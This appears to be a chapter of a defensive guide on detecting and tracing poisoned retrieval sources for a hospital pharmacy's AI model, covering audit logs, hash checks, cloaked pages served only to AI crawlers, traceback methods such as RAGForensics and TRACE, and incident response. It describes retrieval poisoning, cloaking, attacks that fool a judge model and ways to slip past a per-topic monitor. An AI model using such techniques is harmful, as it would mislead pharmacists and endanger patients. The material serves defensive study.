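Suppose a pharmacist notices that the assistant has given 400 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug whose real limit is 40 mg. The hospital needs to know where the figure came from, who else received it and whether it is still in the store. It can find out only from records it kept while the assistant was in use.

### What to record for every answer

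| Record | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Question, answer, time and user | Who received the wrong dose? |
| Source address, including any redirects | Where did the text come from, and what else came from there? |
| Retrieval time | Did the hospital fetch the page before or after somebody altered it? |
| Hash of the content, with a saved copy | Has the source changed since, and what did it contain before? |
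| Verification result, with the key and version number | Which passages relied on a key that somebody later stole? |
| Passage identifiers and hashes, in prompt order | What exactly did the model read? |
| Model version, settings and instructions | Can the hospital repeat the run, or did a new model cause the error? |

A hash shows that a web page has changed but not what it contained before, so the hospital also needs a saved copy. It already has the manufacturer's original packs, but a web page may be gone by the time anyone investigates. The hospital also needs to record a hash with each passage identifier, because passage 3,812 may contain different text after the next pack arrives.

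An intruder who can edit the log can hide the attack. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) therefore recommends a signed, append-only ledger of data changes. This is the joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies that also described the attack on Wikipedia's snapshots. In the pharmacy, the assistant's account should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them.

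The log will contain pharmacists' questions, some of which mention patients, so the hospital has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it. Deleting everything after a month would protect privacy but destroy the evidence of an attack discovered in the third month. One compromise is to keep the source records and hashes longer than the text of the questions.

### Failed signatures, edits and bursts of new passages

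A failed signature on the manufacturer's pack may only mean that the download was incomplete. The software can fetch the file again and alert a person if the second copy also fails. A change of signing key is more serious unless the old key has signed the new one or the manufacturer has confirmed the change by another route. A new TLS certificate is routine now that certificates expire within months. The monitor should also raise an alarm if the manufacturer's daily statement of the latest version doesn't arrive, because an attacker can withhold updates without causing any signature to fail.

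Unexpected edits are easiest to detect in a feed with a fixed schedule. The pack changes once a month, so any write to its passages between releases needs an explanation. A shared folder changes every day, so a monitor has to compare each day's changes with that folder's normal activity.

Counting new passages across a whole collection will miss a small attack, since Zou and colleagues needed only five passages to change an answer. A better monitor counts new passages by topic and contributor. Five similar passages about one drug, all from one account within an hour, would stand out even on a day when staff added hundreds of others. An attacker can evade this monitor by adding one passage a week from different accounts.

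### Pages that show AI crawlers different text

Some servers send one version of a page to AI crawlers and another to people, a practice called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes three ways of telling visitors apart: by the user-agent string, in which a program identifies itself; by IP address; and by whether the visitor runs the page's JavaScript.

TIME magazine has openly served different pages to AI agents since 28 July 2026. According to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), about 70 agents receive machine-readable pages, on which TIME sells advertising. In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) reports requesting one health article repeatedly from the same machine, changing only the user-agent string. He received 303 KB of HTML when the string identified Chrome, Safari or Google's search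 crawler, but 13 KB of Markdown, a simple text format, when it identified Anthropic's or Perplexity's crawler.

That article had no advertisement in either version. But when Schmalbach requested a list of inventions while identifying as Anthropic's crawler, the Markdown included a long set of questions and answers about Ally Bank, in the bank's marketing language, that did not appear on the page for human readers. In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) found such blocks on about a quarter of the pages he fetched. On those pages, the block made up 41–70% of the bytes and came before the journalism.

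TIME labels the blocks as sponsored, so they are advertising rather than tampering, although The Media Copilot reports that Perplexity called the ads deceptive. The practice may spread. Digiday reports that TIME's sales team is pitching the ads to brands that already offer their own websites in Markdown.

Retrieval can separate the advertisement from its label. Lane points out that the label appears once, at the top of a block that can be 20 KB long. If software splits the page into passages, those from the middle of the block will contain the advertiser's claims and TIME's address but no label. He inferred this from the structure of the page and didn't measure how any assistant handles it. Ingestion software can prevent this by copying the label to every passage from the block.

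Attackers could use the same technique without any label. The security company SPLX demonstrated this with a website for a fictional product designer. According to CyberScoop, people saw an ordinary professional biography, while AI crawlers received a version full of negative comments about her.

To check for cloaking, the pharmacy can fetch a page once as the assistant normally does and once as an ordinary browser, then compare the text. This test can mislead if the site reacts to the program sending the request. Lane first used a command-line program called curl and found that TIME refused requests in the name of three crawlers. He came up with a business strategy that would explain the refusals, but when he sent the same names from a Python program, TIME returned the Markdown and the ads. After ruling out the headers, he concluded that TIME's delivery network had recognised curl by the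 way it opens a TLS connection. Schmalbach also reported that TIME blocked two of those crawlers, probably for the same reason. Lane now recommends repeating the test with a second, unrelated program.

Many differences between versions are harmless. TIME's ad blocks contain a new identifier on every request, so even two fetches under the same name produce different hashes. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) notes that sites may block automated browsers or serve them different content, often to control unwanted traffic. The monitor should therefore look for differences in substance, such as a dose that appears in only one version.

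Matching versions don't prove that a page is genuine either. A site that recognises the hospital's IP address could send the same false page to both programs, so at least one request should come from another network. Fetching every page several times would slow the assistant down, but repeat fetches are practical for the few pages that an answer about a dose depends on.

### Test questions and changes in sources

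The pharmacy can keep a set of questions whose answers a pharmacist has confirmed, and run them every night and after every update. In the experiment with the validly signed but poisoned knowledge pack, running the researchers' questions every night would have revealed the attack at once.

But the attack had targeted exactly those questions. If an attacker picks one of 5,000 facts at random and the pharmacy tests 200 of them, the test has a 4% chance of including the one the attacker picked. The pharmacy should therefore concentrate its test questions on facts where an error would do the most harm, and keep the list away from people who can edit the collection.

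Each run should also compare the retrieved passages with those from the previous run. A model may phrase the same answer differently from night to night, but a new passage at the top of the results is a clear change, even if the answer is still correct.

The log also shows how often each source supplies passages for a topic. If a website that used to provide 1% of the passages on blood thinners suddenly provides 30%, someone should investigate. Each topic needs its own calculation, since an attack on one drug barely changes the totals for the whole pharmacy. This check won't detect a comment planted on a page that searches already return often, because the source's share stays the same. Comparing the page's text with an earlier saved copy would reveal the comment.

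### Distinguishing tampering from drift

Feeds also change for legitimate reasons, which engineers call drift. NSA and other agencies say that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. They wrote this about the accuracy of a model whose input data changes over time, and it is a weak guide to tampering in a feed. One of their examples of drift is a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which would be abrupt. A regulator that halves a dose limit after a safety review also causes a sudden change. An attacker can make changes slowly, and altering one digit in one leaflet wouldn't noticeably affect any average.

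The cause of a change is a better guide to whether it is legitimate than its speed. A legitimate change usually has an explanation outside the feed, such as a recall notice, a new edition or a new version of the parsing software. It also tends to affect related material consistently. If a dose limit really has changed, the regulator's record, the manufacturer's leaflet and the revision date should all reflect that. A change that favours one product, or that appears in only one copy of the text, is more suspicious.

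If the test answers got worse after both the model and the collection changed, the pharmacy can find the cause by running the questions twice, first with the new model on the old passages and then with the old model on the new passages. If only the second run gives wrong answers, the problem is in the new passages. It could be an honest mistake or tampering, but the first steps are the same because patients need protection from the wrong dose whoever caused it.

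### Why a random sample misses a targeted attack

A hospital with a large collection might check a random sample of it. If a share b of the passages is bad and the hospital checks n of them, then:

chance of finding at least one bad passage = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

For a sample of 3,000 passages:

| Share of passages that are bad | Calculation | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ | 95% |
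| 0.01% | 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ | 26% |
| Five in a million | 1 − 0.999995³⁰⁰⁰ | 1.5% |

The sample works well against a fault that affects many passages, such as a parser that drops decimal points, but it is nearly useless against an attack as small as the one in *PoisonedRAG*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five bad passages, the hospital would have to check about 45% of the collection, whatever its size. If it checks a share s, the chance of missing all five is about (1 − s)⁵, and 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

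At that point the hospital may as well compare every passage with its recorded hash. At the speed Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured on a Raspberry Pi, checking a million passages would take about five seconds, plus the time to read them from disk. The hospital must check both that every stored passage is on the signed list, which reveals additions and edits, and that every passage on the list is in the store, which reveals deletions.

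A full hash comparison is therefore the right check whenever a few altered passages could cause harm. It doesn't detect text that was already false when the publisher signed it. It also misses altered vectors, which need a separate audit, and can't cover pages from live search, which have no signed list. If an intruder can replace both the list and the passages, the altered passages will pass the check.

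Sampling is still useful for work that only a person can do, such as comparing passages with the regulator's records. But if a pharmacist reads 3,000 random passages and finds no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.1% of passages are bad. A collection of a million could still contain nearly 1,000 bad passages. The pharmacist would do better to read the dose passages for the most dangerous drugs.

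### Tracing a wrong answer to a passage

Once somebody reports a wrong answer, the log shows which passages the model read. The hospital then has to find the one responsible. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present as the first system for this purpose, works as follows:

1. It takes the question and the reported wrong answer, and retrieves the five passages closest to the question.
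2. It asks a language model, for each passage, whether the text tries to bring about that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct.
3. It removes the passages that the model flags and retrieves again.
4. It stops when it has five passages that the model has not flagged.

This takes ten calls to the model if five planted passages fill the first set of results. The researchers tested the method on three attacks and three collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The method classified 97.4–99.6% of the passages correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the legitimate passages and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones.

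Asking the assistant which passages it used is simpler but less reliable. In the same tests, this method missed 17–33% of the passages from the two PoisonedRAG attacks, so the sources a model cites cannot replace a log.

The researchers also tried two attacks to mislead the judge. One added a sentence claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer, and the other inserted the correct answer. Accuracy stayed at 96.4% or above. But both attacks used fixed additions, whereas Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the defences they tested by improving the wording of their attacks through repeated attempts.

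A mistaken report can cause harm because the judge looks for passages that support the reported answer and does not check whether that answer is true. If a pharmacist reports a correct dose as wrong, RAGForensics will flag the genuine leaflets. Someone should check the reported answer against another source before the software removes anything.

The method can also suggest that no attack took place. If the hospital removes the flagged passages, asks the question again and still gets the wrong answer, the researchers conclude that the model itself was at fault. They acknowledge that the method can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers, because it relies on searching for a particular false answer.

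Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe TRACE, which needs no report. It runs after retrieval but before the model answers, and measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with vector xᵢ, a passage x and the phrase y:

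influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

The gradient ∇ measures how much the log probability would change if the token's vector moved slightly, and the double bars denote the gradient's length. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. Neighbouring tokens are joined into a phrase. If the same phrase turns up in several passages, TRACE repeats the measurement with that phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:", and raises an alarm if influential words again recur across passages. In the dose example, the recurring phrase might be "400 mg", and from this the pharmacist could see what answer the attacker wanted the assistant to give.

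Chen and colleagues compared TRACE with their own version of RAGForensics on the same three collections. Both methods used the small open models listed below, so these RAGForensics figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Each cell gives the TRACE figure first.

| Model | Attacks detected | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95–99% / 92–96% | 1.1–1.3 / 8.8–9.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 96–99% / 86–99% | 8.9–9.1 / 17.0–17.2 |
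| Phi-4-mini | 98–100% / 85–93% | 1.0–1.1 / 5.4–6.4 |

These detection rates come from a setting that favours catching attacks over avoiding false alarms. At a more balanced setting, TRACE caught about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. A pharmacy that asks 200 questions a day would get about 26 false alarms. When at least three honest passages supported the same correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%, although there were only 17 such questions. The pharmacy's rate could be closer to 39%, because its leaflets often agree.

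Like the attention filter, TRACE needs access to the model's internals, and it isn't designed to catch a single planted passage. Chen and colleagues recommend it only for a first screening. After a confirmed error, RAGForensics suits the pharmacy better. It takes a few seconds longer per question, but that hardly matters in an investigation.

RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), narrows the collection to a few dozen candidates, scores how responsible each one is for the wrong answer and sets a new threshold for every incident. RAGCharacter, from *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), looks for the exact characters responsible. It logs the evidence in the prompt when the assistant answers, then hides parts of that evidence and reruns the model to see which parts produced the error. RAGCharacter could point a pharmacist to one altered number in an otherwise genuine leaflet, but only if the hospital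 had saved the prompt.

None of these methods identifies who planted the text, so the hospital has to trace the passage's provenance back to a file, a key or an account to find out.

### Responding to a confirmed false passage

If a false dose may have reached a patient, the hospital should warn its staff at once, before the investigation is complete. The remaining steps follow in order because each depends on the one before it.

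1. Quarantine the passage and everything else from the same source, so that searches no longer return it. Blocking is better than deleting, which would destroy evidence. The block also has to cover saved answers and cached pages.
2. Revoke whatever allowed the attacker to make the change, such as a signing key, an access token or an employee's account. Otherwise the attacker can plant the passage again as soon as the hospital removes it.
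3. Restore the text from the last good snapshot. The latest backup may already contain the false passage, so the hospital has to use the log to find when its hash first appeared.
4. Rebuild the vectors and the index from the restored text, then run the test questions, including the one that failed.
5. Search the log for every answer whose prompt contained the passage. The hospital can run those questions again without it, and have a pharmacist review any answer that changes.
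6. Notify the people who received affected answers, the source of the passage and other organisations that use the same feed. They can look for the passage's hash in their own stores.

The third step can conflict with the protection against old packs. If the hospital tries to reinstall July's pack in August, its software will reject the lower sequence number, so the manufacturer has to issue the clean text again with a new number and signature. It also has to carry over any genuine warnings added after July, or the repair will remove them.

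Companies that run search services can quarantine a source for all their users at once. Shah (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* that a group called Ask Silver found links to counterfeit shops in ChatGPT's answers, and that OpenAI permanently removed the reported sites from its search index. OpenAI didn't specify any long-term measures to keep out similar sites. Removing an address stops one fake shop, but its owner can register another domain. Someone also needs to tell people who have already paid that the shop was fake.

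### What the joint guidance asks of live feeds

The May 2025 guidance covers data used "to train and operate" AI systems, but most of its detailed advice concerns training. Much of that advice applies directly to the manufacturer's pack. NSA and its partner agencies ask organisations to verify a dataset before taking it in, sign it on arrival, check hashes, record every later change and restrict access. They also tell developers to abort a training run and audit the database if its certificate fails a check. For the pharmacy, the equivalent is an assistant that refuses to answer from a store that has failed its hash comparison.

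The advice fits live search less well because a hash check needs an original to compare with, and the agencies acknowledge that web-crawled data has no trusted original. They suggest relying on consensus, for instance by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This fails when the sites have copied each other. For health care, the guidance recommends continuous monitoring and direct analysis of the input data, which supports logging what the assistant reads. It mentions incident response planning as part of operating a system, but lets the organisation decide the order of steps after a poisoned answer.

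The British agency's December 2025 post on prompt injection deals more directly with text that a model reads while answering, but it concerns injected instructions rather than false doses.

The agencies' strictest advice on web-crawled data is not to use it if an organisation lacks the resources to check it, at least until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. They meant this advice for stored datasets. A hospital that applied the same rule to live search would turn search off for questions about doses but leave it on for news of shortages, where a pharmacist can check a claim with the supplier before acting on it.
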